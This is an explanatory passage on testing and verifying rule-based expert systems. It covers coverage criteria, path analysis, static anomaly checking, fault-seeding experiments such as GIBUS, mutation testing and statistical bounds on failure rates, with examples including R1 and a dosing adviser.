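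Coverage can also expose missing rules if the tester knows what the tests leave out. Suppose a set of tests includes no cases involving children but still covers the whole rule base. Barr's reasoning implies that the rule base has no rules specific to children, since the tests would not have covered them.

Barr also used coverage to decide which rules to remove. In a 76-rule prototype for diagnosing rheumatic diseases, static analysis led to the removal of five rules. Barr then assumed that the test cases were complete and removed another 20 rules that the coverage results showed to be unnecessary. This is risky in a safety-related system because ordinary cases would not fire a rule for a rare and dangerous drug combination. Deleting that rule would raise the coverage figure even though no tests had been added.

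### One test that satisfies all five criteria

An invented alarm system has four rules:

1. If A and B, then X.
2. If C, then X.
3. If X and D, then sound the alarm.
4. If E, then sound the alarm.

Barr counts paths starting from the inputs, which have one path each. Path counts are multiplied for parts joined by "and" and added for alternative routes. "A and B" gives 1 × 1 = 1 path to X, and C gives another, so X has two. "X and D" gives 2 × 1 = 2 paths to the alarm, and E adds one more. The three paths start from A, B and D together, from C and D together, and from E alone.

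If the engine fires every rule whose conditions hold, a single test with A to E all true fires all four rules. It also reaches the only final conclusion and the only intermediate one, connects X and every input to the alarm, and uses every link, so it satisfies all five criteria. If the engine stops at the first alarm, the same test might fire only rule 4, so coverage depends on the engine as well as on the rules and the tests.

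The test is nevertheless very weak. Suppose rule 1 should have read "A or B". The program then fails to sound a necessary alarm in two of the 32 possible cases, those where D is true, exactly one of A and B is true, and C and E are false. The test with everything true catches neither. Or suppose the experts forgot a fifth rule, "if F, then sound the alarm". With F as a sixth input, the program is wrong in 11 of 64 cases. A tester can satisfy any coverage measure based on the four existing rules without trying any of those 11 cases.

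The test would even miss an error in a rule that it fires. If rule 3 had the wrong conclusion, such as switching on a light, rule 4 would still sound the alarm and the test would pass. Testing each of the three paths separately removes this masking.

In the earlier example, the adviser withholds a drug if kidney function is poor, liver function is poor and the patient is frail, and it has two alternative rules for each finding. Barr's method gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. Two tests can satisfy All-edges by covering every link, one using the first rule for each finding and one using the second, but they leave six of the eight combinations untried. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Barr (1997) added nothing at an "and", which would give only four paths here. A tester who reports path coverage should therefore state how they counted the paths.

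### What counts as a path

Researchers also disagreed about which rules belong together in a path. Preece compares their methods on five rules: P implies Q; Q implies R; Q and R imply S; P implies S; R and S imply T. The input P alone is enough to fire all five.

EVA, a set of checking tools from Lockheed, lists four paths to T. One consists of only the fourth and fifth rules, which cannot produce T by themselves because the fifth rule also needs R. COVER, a later tool from Concordia University and Bell Canada, lists two complete paths. Both use the first, second and fifth rules, plus either the third or the fourth rule to supply S.

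Kiper's method, published in 1992, draws an arrow to a rule only if the rule can fire once all the rules leading up to it have fired. The tester therefore has to track which facts are known at every point. Tracking these facts excludes false dependencies, but Grossner, Preece and colleagues, in *Exploring the Structure of Rule Based Systems* (1993), judged that it takes a great deal of computation. Preece also found it unclear whether Kiper's graph of the five rules was the only one the method allowed. A later thesis, *Tool for Structural Testing of Rule-based System*, noted that researchers still needed to try the algorithm on large rule bases.

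Grossner and colleagues defined a path as a set of dependent rules that together produce a combination of facts marking a meaningful step in solving the problem. The designer lists these combinations first. Every rule in the set must receive the facts that other rules can supply, and every fact the rules add must either enable another rule in the set or form part of the result. In the dosing adviser, if the step is "set a dose", rules 1 and 2 form one path and rule 3 forms another.

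They built a program called Path Hunter to find these paths and applied it to the Blackbox Expert, which solves a puzzle by firing beams into a grid and working out where balls are hidden. The Blackbox Expert's 442 CLIPS rules became 512 in the analysis, because Path Hunter splits a rule whose action contains an "if" into separate rules. Path Hunter found 516 paths, typically with five or six rules each, and the designer confirmed that they were accurate and meaningful. The analysis also exposed faults in the design. One rule belonged to no path, and in some places the designer had used the same term for two slightly different situations.

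The total of 516 paths is surprisingly small. Preece reports that for parts of ONCOCIN, a system that advised on cancer treatment, the minimum number of paths grew from 30 to 8,163 as the number of rules grew from four to 29. The difference comes partly from how Path Hunter counts paths. It groups rules with the same conditions and conclusions, so one listed path can stand for several real ones. If a step produces too many paths, the designer can also divide it into smaller steps with shorter paths. This makes the analysis manageable, but a tester can then exercise every short path without trying the combinations that run across several steps. Full path coverage of the Blackbox Expert would therefore not guarantee that every real path, or every combination across steps, had been tested.

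Measuring path coverage also requires judgement. *Validating dynamic properties of rule-based systems* (Preece, Grossner and Radhakrishnan, 1996) describes Path Tracer, which compares the engine's record of rule firings with the paths from Path Hunter. A firing can sometimes match more than one rule in the analysis, for instance when a rule adds fewer facts than expected because some are already present. Path Tracer therefore offers three ways of counting. In an example path with six links, where the match for the last rule is uncertain, the conservative count is two links, the moderate count is four and the liberal count is six, so the same run covers 33, 67 or 100 per cent of the path. A safety argument should use the conservative figure, because an uncertain match is not evidence that the tests exercised the rule.

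A system can also complete paths without getting the right answer. Preece, Grossner and Radhakrishnan ran the Blackbox Expert on ten random puzzles, five times each, withholding more data each time. With most of the data missing, it still achieved more than 60 per cent as many goals as before under the liberal count. But its average score was 291, where 300 is the worst possible, so it had solved almost nothing. Many of the goals it reached were housekeeping steps, such as abandoning a line of reasoning or ending the game.

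### Checking the rules without running them

Some faults are easier to find by examining the rules than by running tests. The ONCOCIN project at Stanford produced what Preece describes as probably the first tool for this, in 1982. Such static checks look for four kinds of anomaly:

- Redundancy: removing a rule would never change a final conclusion.
- Ambivalence: some possible input leads to contradictory conclusions.
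- Circularity: the rules can form a loop.
- Deficiency: for some possible input, the system fails to reach a conclusion that it should reach.

A consistency checker looks mainly for contradictions, redundant rules and loops, and a completeness checker looks for signs of missing knowledge. Many of these checks need no requirement specific to the system, unlike the solver checks described earlier, which are used to find out whether a stated dangerous output is possible.

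KB-Reducer, a tool from AT&T, can detect the contradiction in Rushby's four rules, which earlier tools missed because they compared rules only in pairs. It works out the smallest combinations of inputs that lead to each conclusion, however long the chain of rules. In Rushby's example, D follows from P alone or Q alone, and not-D follows from Q alone or R alone. Because Q leads to both D and not-D, KB-Reducer reports a contradiction. It also reports P together with R as a potential contradiction, unless an engineer has declared that they cannot occur together.

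In the worst case, n inputs give 3^n combinations, because each input can be true, false or absent. For 25 inputs, that is about 850 billion. Real rule bases distinguish far fewer cases. KB-Reducer checked a 570-rule system in ten hours and generated 35,000 combinations. Boeing later used a version of KB-Reducer to find faults in its own systems and did not encounter the worst case.

Static checks can use only the knowledge that someone has given them. EVA could not detect that "male" and "pregnant" were contradictory until an engineer declared them incompatible. Missing rules are even harder to detect. COVER looks for combinations of related inputs that lead to no conclusion, and it treats inputs as related if existing rules connect them. If no rule connects a drug with the patient's age, COVER may miss the gap.

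An anomaly also may not be a fault, so an engineer has to investigate each report. For example, two contradictory rules may be harmless if conflict resolution always chooses the right one. Preece found that the simplest checks in COVER, such as looking for conditions that nothing can satisfy, detected the highest percentage of faults.

### The satellite-battery experiment

In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet planted known faults in a realistic system, GIBUS, to compare static checks with testing. Electronique Serge Dassault developed GIBUS for the European Space Agency to monitor the batteries of satellites in low orbit and advise their operators. The batteries power a satellite while it passes through the Earth's shadow, for 35 to 40 minutes at a time. Discharging them too far shortens their life, and in extreme cases it can produce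 hydrogen and destroy the satellite.

Of GIBUS's 207 rules, 82 detected faulty inputs and anomalies, 42 calculated values from a model of the batteries, 64 diagnosed abnormal behaviour and 19 gave advice. The developers had already validated the system, so the researchers treated the existing version as correct. Different people then independently seeded faults into three copies, 26 in each of the first two and 25 in the third. They chose faults that developers might plausibly make, such as referring to the wrong battery attribute or leaving out a rule, without considering what the tools could detect.

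The researchers used a consistency checker, a simple completeness checker and a testing tool on each faulty version. The testing tool generated three sets of inputs from the correct version, with 14, 29 and 38 cases, intended to fire 10, 37.5 and 46 per cent of the rules. They took the expected answers from the correct version. When a tool reported a problem, the researchers tried to trace it to a fault using the documentation and an older implementation of GIBUS. They then compared the faults they identified with the planted ones.

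| Tool | Version 1 (26 faults) | Version 2 (26 faults) | Version 3 (25 faults) | All versions (77 faults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checker | 9 (35%) | 11 (42%) | 10 (40%) | 30 (39%) |
| Completeness checker | 7 (27%) | 11 (42%) | 8 (32%) | 26 (34%) |
| Testing tool | 8 (31%) | 9 (35%) | 8 (32%) | 25 (32%) |
| At least one tool | 16 (62%) | 22 (85%) | 17 (68%) | 55 (71%) |

Each tool found less than half of the faults in every version, but the tools complemented one another. Thirty-one faults were found by only one tool: 13 by the completeness checker, ten by the testing tool and eight by the consistency checker. A team that relied on testing alone would have missed 52 of the 77 faults. The results by type of fault explain much of the difference between the tools.

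| Type of fault | Seeded | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Testing tool | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong attribute value | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty condition | 13 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Faulty conclusion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing rule | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
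| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The tools found only one of ten wrong numbers, which is the most worrying result for a safety argument. A wrong threshold can be as dangerous as a missing rule, but it gives a static check nothing to flag. The testing tool chose values at random instead of near the thresholds in the rules. Suppose the dosing adviser should reduce the dose above a creatinine level of 150, but a developer typed 250. A whole number chosen at random between 20 and 1,500 has about a 7 per cent chance of falling in the affected range, from 151 to 250. A single test at 250, the value in the faulty rule, would expose the error if the oracle knew the correct dose.

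Miller's Generic Testing Method, which Preece describes, targets such mistakes. It tests a numeric condition with up to five values: one on the threshold, one just inside it, one just outside it, and one far away on each side. A rule with three such conditions needs up to 125 tests, so Miller also suggested weaker versions with one or three values per condition.

The completeness checker found five of the six missing rules, because removing a rule often leaves a fact that nothing produces or nothing uses. This result is probably optimistic, because the checker had information from the correct version about which facts the rules should use as inputs, intermediate results and outputs. In normal development, experts would have to supply this information, and those who forgot a rule might also forget its inputs.

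Comparing against the correct version also let the researchers dismiss any static anomaly that appeared in both versions, which saved them from investigating many false alarms. In testing, it let them detect numerical differences too small for an expert to notice. However, the testing tool reached fewer than half the rules and used no cases chosen by experts. The researchers also ignored differences in which rules fired if these would have made a removed rule or condition too easy to spot. The figures are therefore a better guide to what each method tends to miss than to how many faults a well-funded test programme would find.

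Test results also took the longest to analyse. For each version, the researchers spent two days on them, compared with four hours on the completeness checker's results and two hours on the consistency checker's. The consistency checker identifies the suspicious rule, whereas a failed test shows a wrong answer that may be several rules away from its cause. These figures exclude experts' time because no experts were available.

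In an earlier study, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota reached almost the opposite conclusion. According to Preece and colleagues, they seeded faults into a 41-rule system for semiconductor manufacturing. Manual testing methods were laborious but highly effective, and the consistency checker performed poorly. The system was small enough to test exhaustively, so the success of testing may not carry over to larger rule bases. The consistency checker compared only pairs of rules, so the study was not a fair test of later tools.

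### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The GIBUS experiment provides some evidence on whether tests that fire more rules find more faults. The researchers ran the same three sets of tests on each faulty version. In versions 2 and 3, the sets that fired more rules found more faults, and the number of faults found seemed to rise faster than coverage. In version 1, the set designed to fire 46 per cent of the rules found fewer faults than the one designed to fire 37.5 per cent. The researchers saw no obvious reason for this.

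A larger set that included all the cases from a smaller one should never detect fewer failures, so either the tool chose different cases for the larger set or the researchers traced fewer of the failures to their causes. Either way, the choice of cases and the quality of the analysis can matter more than a moderate increase in coverage. The sets with higher coverage also contained more cases, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of coverage from that of running more tests. Three sets of tests on one system are also too few to establish a general relationship.

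In a smaller experiment described by Preece, researchers planted in ONCOCIN ten errors that an expert had suggested as likely. A program called ScriptGen used separate knowledge of how cancer treatment should proceed to generate tests, which detected five of the errors. Redundant rules could hide errors from ScriptGen, because one rule can produce the right answer when another is faulty. Preece therefore recommends running static checks before testing.

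Low coverage is much better evidence of incomplete tests than high coverage is of correct rules. If a rule never fired during testing, an error in its conclusion cannot have shown up, so the tester knows that the tests are incomplete. A rule that fired may still be wrong, because the test may have used a value for which the error made no difference, or another rule may have hidden the error.

### Mutation testing

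Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a mistake in the rules, not only whether they reach the rules. A program makes many copies of the rule base, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted condition or an "and" turned into an "or". The tester runs the same tests on each mutant, and the tests detect it if at least one output differs from that of the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect. Calculating the score requires no oracle, because the tester compares each mutant's outputs only with those of the original.

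The alarm system has ten simple mutants. Four delete one rule each, four delete one condition from rule 1 or rule 3, and two change the "and" in those rules to "or". The table compares three sets of tests. Any input not listed is false.

| Tests | Barr's criteria satisfied | Mutants detected | Reveals that rule 1 should say "A or B" | Reveals the missing rule for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and E all true | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | No | No |
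| One test per path: A, B and D; C and D; E | 5 of 5 | 4 of 10 | No | No |
| The same three, plus A and D; B and D; A and B | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | Yes | No |

The three sets have the same coverage but very different mutation scores. The single test detects no mutants because the alarm has three independent causes, and no single change removes them all. Testing each path separately detects the deleted rules. The last three tests are near misses, in which one necessary condition is absent and the program should stay silent. They detect the mutants that sound the alarm too easily.

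The near misses also expose the real error in rule 1, but only with a good oracle. When A and D are true, the program doesn't sound the alarm, and someone has to know that it should. If the tester takes the expected answers from the existing rules, the test passes despite the error.

Even a perfect mutation score does not reveal that the rule for F is missing. Deleting rule 4 imitates a missing rule, but the tester already has a test for E because rule 4 exists. No mutant of the four rules adds an input that none of them uses. To find such omissions, testers need cases from outside the rule base, such as clinical guidelines, accident reports or the classes discussed in the previous section.

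Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. In Preece's five-rule example, deleting "P implies S" changes no conclusion, because the first three rules still derive S from P. An engineer has to identify such mutants by hand or with a static check, or they will lower the score unfairly. Mutation testing can also require many runs, up to a million for a rule base with 2,000 mutants and 500 tests, although the tester can stop running a mutant as soon as one test detects it.

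Testers sometimes plant faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a set of tests finds 25 of 77 planted faults, as in the GIBUS experiment, and also finds eight real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were originally about 8 × 77 / 25, or 25, real faults, and 17 remain. But the GIBUS tests found six of 13 faulty conditions and only one of ten wrong numbers. If the real faults were all faulty conditions, the estimated original total would be about 17, and if they were all wrong numbers, it would be 80. The estimate depends heavily on whether the planted faults resemble the developers' own mistakes.

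## Estimating the failure rate from test results

The failure rate depends partly on how often users enter the inputs that reach each remaining fault, so even a correct count of those faults would not be enough to calculate it. To support a claim about the rate, the tester has to run cases in the proportions in which they occur in real use, and then work out what the results imply.

### When every test passes

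Let p be the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen use, such as one consultation of the dosing adviser. The tester draws n cases from the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in real use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so if the draws are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n.

Suppose all n tests pass. A large p would make that result unlikely, so the tester chooses a small probability α and rules out every value of p for which n passes would be less likely than α. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)^n = α, which gives an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/n). Setting α to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent confidence bound, which is close to 3/n for large n. For ten tests, the number of cases in MYCIN's meningitis study, the upper bound on p would be 25.9 per cent, and for 50 tests it would be 5.8 per cent.

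| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Passes needed, 95% confidence | Passes needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more tests, but lowering the claimed rate tenfold takes ten times as many. The formula does not include the number of rules or the size of the input space, so a sample of 2,995 supports the same claim about a system with 2^50 possible inputs as about one with a million, provided that the sample follows the profile.

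The 95 per cent means that testers who always apply this rule will accept at most one in 20 of the systems whose failure rate is at or above the limit. It is not the probability that this particular system is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the tester sets the upper limit on p at the value for which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5 per cent. A tester can still support a given limit when a test fails, but needs more tests. Supporting a limit of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests with no failures, about 4,740 with one, 6,300 with two and 7,750 with three.

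The tester has to fix the number of tests and the permitted number of failures in advance. Suppose a team plans 2,995 tests with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the run to 4,742 tests without changing the system, accepting it if there are no more failures. If the true failure rate is exactly one in 1,000, the team has a 5 per cent chance of accepting the system at the first stage and a further 2.6 per cent chance at the second, so its real confidence is about 92 per cent instead of 95.

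For systems that fail more often, an approximation is enough. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995) uses the example of a program that must recommend the right pavement repair at least 90 per cent of the time. If the program is right in 93 per cent of cases in a small initial trial, the margin is 3 percentage points. Dividing that by 1.96, the usual factor for 95 per cent confidence, gives a permitted standard error of 0.0153, so the sample must contain at least 0.93 × 0.07 / 0.0153², or about 278 cases. If the trial result is only 91 per cent, the same formula gives 3,147 cases, because distinguishing 91 per cent from 90 per cent requires a large sample.

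This approximation needs at least five observed failures, so it does not suit a system that rarely fails. For such systems the handbook uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The exact calculation above also works for these systems, and a computer can do it for any number of failures.

### Repairs restart the count

The bound applies only to a program that stays unchanged during testing. Suppose the dosing adviser fails test 2,000 of 2,995, a developer corrects a rule, and the corrected program passes the remaining 995 tests. Those 995 passes bound its failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, instead of the 0.1 per cent that 2,995 passes would have given.

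Rushby points out that a repair may fail to remove the fault and may introduce new ones, which can cause failures on inputs that used to work. Testers therefore repeat the earlier cases after each change, which is called regression testing. This can expose new faults, but passing the old cases again is not new evidence of a low failure rate, because developers keep making repairs until those cases pass.

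A tester who wants to keep the earlier results has to make a further assumption, such as that the repair introduced no new failures. An analysis of the rules might support this. The tester can then count all 2,995 tests, including the one failure, and put an upper bound of 0.16 per cent on the failure rate.

Reliability growth models assume much more, including that testing and repair make failures rarer at a predictable pace. In the model that Rushby describes as the most accurate, every fault is equally likely to cause a failure in any hour, and each failure leads on average to the removal of a fixed fraction of a fault. His example is a program with 90 faults that initially fails ten times per hour of computing, where each failure leads to the removal of 0.9 of a fault. The rate falls to 5 failures an hour after 50 failures, and the model predicts one failure every 2,200 hours after 100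 hours of computing. A program that ran unchanged for 100 hours without failing would support a claim of only one failure every 33 hours, so the much lower predicted rate depends on the model's assumptions.

The data give reason to doubt that faults are so alike. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reproduce figures from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who removed bugs one at a time from several programs and estimated the failure rate after each removal. In one program, removing the third bug cut the probability of failure per input from 0.107 to 0.0026, a factor of about 40. Removing the fourth cut it only to 0.0021. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates. After six removals, the line gives a rate of about 0.00026, one third of the measured rate. Because the model is this optimistic within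 the data it was fitted to, it is a poor basis for predictions beyond them.

In 1988, Rushby knew of no systematic failure data for expert systems or any other AI software, and thought it rash to guess whether the conventional models would predict anything about it. A safety argument should therefore count only the tests of the final version, unless it justifies the extra assumption needed to count tests of earlier versions.

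### Rare but dangerous inputs

A system can have a low overall failure rate and still fail very often in a small group. Suppose dialysis patients account for one in 1,000 of the dosing adviser's consultations. A random sample of 3,000 cases contains three such consultations on average and has a 5 per cent chance of containing none. If the sample has exactly three and all pass, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate among dialysis patients is below 63 per cent.

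The overall bound still holds, because even a 63 per cent failure rate in this group would add only 0.063 percentage points to the total. But the bound is an average over all patients, and a full dose may be far more dangerous for a dialysis patient than for anyone else. Rushby accepts that plain random testing treats all failures as equally serious. Where some failures could endanger life, he suggests modifying the method so that the inputs likely to cause them are tested early. He suggests finding those inputs by fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

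Stratified sampling is the statistical form of that remedy. The tester divides uses into classes, as in partition testing, but then draws cases at random within each class according to the profile. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of real use and has failure rate pᵢ, the overall failure rate is the sum of wᵢpᵢ. The tester can therefore run more tests in classes where a failure would do more harm, then weight each class's observed failure rate by wᵢ to estimate the overall rate.

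If the adviser passed 299 tests on randomly chosen dialysis cases, that would bound its failure rate in that group below 1 per cent. Collecting 299 dialysis cases by sampling from all consultations would take about 299,000 tests. Hospitals can often find the cases by searching their records for past dialysis patients, so the tester does not have to wait for new ones.

Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. To be 95 per cent confident in both bounds at once, the tester can set each at 97.5 per cent confidence. That takes 3,688 passes to bound the failure rate below 0.1 per cent for the routine class and 368 to bound it below 1 per cent for the dialysis class. The overall limit is 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.101 per cent.

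This solution works only for classes that somebody has thought of. If the adviser mishandles patients who take a particular herbal remedy, and nobody has defined a class for them, the sample may include no such patients.

### Building a profile

For a program that answers one fixed set of questions, the profile can be a list of patient types with their frequencies. Many expert systems are interactive, so their profiles must also describe the order in which users enter facts, the questions they skip and the entries they correct. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) defines the population to sample as all possible scenarios of use, each weighted by how often it occurs.

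Whittaker and Thomason (1994), in *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, describe one way to generate such scenarios. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one to another. For the dosing adviser, the states might be "nothing entered", "creatinine entered", "infection entered" and "finished". Suppose nurses enter the creatinine first in 70 per cent of sessions and the infection next in 90 per cent of those sessions. A test generator that follows these probabilities will produce that sequence in about 63 per cent of its runs. This order caused the adviser to recommend a full dose under CLIPS's "depth" strategy, so a profile that recorded the facts but not their order could badly misjudge how often the failure would occur.

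In its basic form, the chain simplifies real use by assuming that the next step depends only on the current state, so modelling a nurse who behaves differently after correcting an earlier mistake requires an extra state. Logs of an existing system are the best source for the chain's probabilities, but a hospital installing its first dosing adviser has none, and the adviser's recommendations may change how people use it.

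### When the profile is wrong

If the profile used in testing is wrong, but no input is more than r times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing. This follows because the failure rate in use is the sum of u(x), the probability of input x in use, over all the inputs that cause failures. Each u(x) is at most r·t(x), where t(x) is the probability of x in testing, and the sum of t(x) over the same inputs is the failure rate in testing. With r = 10, a bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate in testing gives a bound of one in 100 in use. The tester can compensate by running about r times as many tests.

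The argument fails if some inputs occur in use but could never occur in the tests, because r is then infinite. People who write test generators often leave out blanks, typing errors and contradictory entries because they think of them as mistakes. If such inputs make up 0.5 per cent of real use and none is in the test profile, the tester has to raise the bound by up to 0.5 percentage points.

Stratified results are much more useful when the profile changes. Suppose the adviser moves to a kidney ward where dialysis patients make up 20 per cent of consultations instead of 0.1 per cent. These patients are now 200 times as likely as in the original profile, so by the general argument a bound of 0.1 per cent rises to 20 per cent, which is useless. With separate bounds of 0.1 per cent for routine patients and 1 per cent for dialysis patients, the tester only has to change the weights, which gives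 a bound of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 per cent. This assumes that the dialysis patients on the new ward resemble those in the tests.

Testers can also distort the profile by accident, for example by skipping any input that has already come up, a common practice that Rushby discusses. Skipping repeats saves effort, but it makes every input count equally, so the results need a correction before they can estimate the failure rate in use.

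### Dependent tests and an oracle that misses failures

The formula (1 − p)^n applies only if the tests are independent. If 3,000 cases come from 300 patients who each appear ten times with nearly identical data, the system will probably treat all ten alike. There are then only about 300 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. It is safest to count patients rather than consultations. In a monitoring system that reads a sensor every second, successive readings are even more alike, so the sensible unit to count may be a whole episode, such as one equipment fault from start to finish.

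Dependence also arises inside the system. An inference engine that keeps facts from one case to the next may pass a test only because of what an earlier case left behind. Testers can prevent this by restarting the system before each case. But if users will run the system for weeks without a restart, testers should also test long sessions and count each session as one test.

An imperfect oracle weakens the bound in a similar way. If the oracle recognises only a fraction d of failures and misses the others at random, the tester sees failures at a rate of d × p, so a bound on the observed rate must be divided by d to give a bound on p. With d = 0.8, supporting a limit of one in 1,000 takes 3,744 apparent passes. If the profile may also be wrong by a factor of two, the number rises to 7,488.

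Planted errors give an estimate of d, with its own margin of error. A judge that passes ten of 100 planted errors might, at 95 per cent confidence, miss up to about 16 per cent of similar errors, so dividing by 0.84 is safer than dividing by 0.9. This correction doesn't help if the oracle cannot detect one kind of failure at all. A panel that never checks for drug interactions has d = 0 for them, so even a million passes would provide no evidence about how often the adviser overlooks one.

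### What R1's acceptance test could support

The testing of R1, the program that configured orders for VAX computers, shows several of these difficulties. McDermott, its developer, reports in *The Formative Years* that Digital, the manufacturer, ran the 50 most recently booked orders through R1 in October and November 1979. Six experts checked the results in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and all but two involved finer detail than the human configurers worked out. After each batch, the developers corrected the faults and ran the failed orders again with the next batch.

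Recent orders are a better sample for estimating a failure rate than hand-picked difficult ones, because the sample should include trivial orders in the proportion in which customers place them. Rushby called the choice of recent orders naive, which is fair if the aim is to find faults, but for estimating a failure rate the weakness was in the conclusions people drew from the results.

If the 12 mistakes were in 12 different orders, R1 got 24 per cent of the orders wrong. If we ignore the repairs, 12 failures in 50 tests show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 36 per cent. This result was compatible with the developers' original commitment to configure at least 75 per cent of orders correctly. After the test, however, people at Digital expected R1 soon to get at least 90 per cent right. To support that figure with the same confidence, they would have needed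 29 orders in a row without a mistake, all run on the final version. Even a final batch of ten orders without a mistake would have shown only that the failure rate was below 25.9 per cent.

McDermott's figures help explain why a human expert was still modifying 40 to 50 per cent of R1's configurations a year later. From May to December 1980, the staff who supervised R1 in the plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three groups were faults in R1's knowledge, so those faults affected about 24 per cent of orders (three fifths of 40 per cent).

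That matches the rate in the acceptance test almost exactly. This may be a coincidence, because the categories are rough and one order may have contained several mistakes. But it suggests that the 50 orders were a better guide to R1's later failure rate than the optimism that followed the test. The experts had seen R1 fail on up to a quarter of a realistic sample, and everyone assumed that fixing those failures would prevent most others. McDermott concluded that R1 had been given "only a tiny fraction of the set of possible orders".

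The system in use was also no longer the one the experts had tested. In the first half of 1980, McDermott's group rewrote R1 in a new version of its rule language and reduced it from about 750 rules to 500. By June the average order had become significantly more complex, so the operational profile had changed too. By December the developers had added about 100 rules to supply missing knowledge identified from the problem reports.

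A larger test would have taken a long time because experts served as the oracle. At an hour an order, they would have needed 2,995 hours, or about 75 working weeks, to check enough orders to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. R1 took about two and a half minutes of computing per order, so it could have produced all the configurations in just over five days.

### Using the profile to test a rule base

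Profiles are easier to obtain for rule-based systems that monitor networks, because a network's logs can record how often each event occurs. *Reliability testing of rule-based systems* (Avritzer, Ros and Weyuker, 1996), from AT&T Bell Labs, describes an algorithm for such testing and the researchers' experience of using it on an industrial network-monitoring system. At the time, companies were increasingly using rules to monitor and control large real-time systems of this kind.

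When the profile is known in this detail, the tester can test the most common inputs one by one instead of sampling at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surveillance system can receive 5,000 combinations of alarms and that the 300 most common account for 99.5 per cent of events. If the system treats every occurrence of a combination alike, one correct response to each of the 300 shows that it fails on at most 0.5 per cent of events. Random testing would need 598 tests without a failure to support the same limit, and would do so with only 95 per cent confidence.

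The list leaves out all 4,700 rare combinations, probably including the one that a fire in a telephone exchange would produce. It is also adequate only if the system always responds the same way to a given combination, which would be untrue if the response depended on the timing of the alarms. A tester could use the list for routine events and then add rare combinations, starting with those that could cause the most harm.

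A coverage figure is more informative when the tester also knows how often the untested rules would fire in use. For example, tests might fire 150 of 200 rules. If the logs show that at least one of the other 50 would fire in 2 per cent of consultations, the tester should treat all of those consultations as possible failures. If the figure is 40 per cent, the tests have missed much of what the system does. This calculation doesn't account for rules that are missing from the system.

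### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Regulators have asked for failure rates in aircraft controls and similar systems that are too low for any feasible amount of testing to confirm. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. Their main example is a system with a one-in-a-billion (10^−9) probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures, on average.

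| Copies on test at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Stopping at the first failure makes the test as short as possible but leaves a large risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. Reliability growth models do not make the testing time practical. For the program from Nagel and Skrivan's experiment, Butler and Finelli's fitted line implies that developers must find and remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

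Testing takes less time for a system that people consult only occasionally, if a computer can run the tests much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that, for the same ten-hour target and with each test taking a tenth of a second, the expected duration of testing falls from 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second to 31.7 years for one input an hour and 1.32 years for one a day. They warn that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and that checking the answer also takes time.

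Many expert systems are slow in this sense. If a checking program serves as the oracle, as it does for the aircraft load planner's centre of gravity, and each test takes a tenth of a second, 2,995,731 tests take three and a half days. Computing time therefore allows a claim of one dangerous plan in a million, but a claim of one in a billion would take nine and a half years of testing. The profile becomes the weak point long before that, because a generator that never produces 1 in 100,000 of the inputs that occur in service cannot support a claim of one failure in a million.

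Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a degree of belief before the tests and revises it in light of the results. Suppose the assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate p and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n passes, the probability that the next m uses will all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If 3,000 tests have passed, there is a 50 per cent chance that the next 3,000 uses will all succeed, and only a 9 per cent chance that the next 30,000 will.

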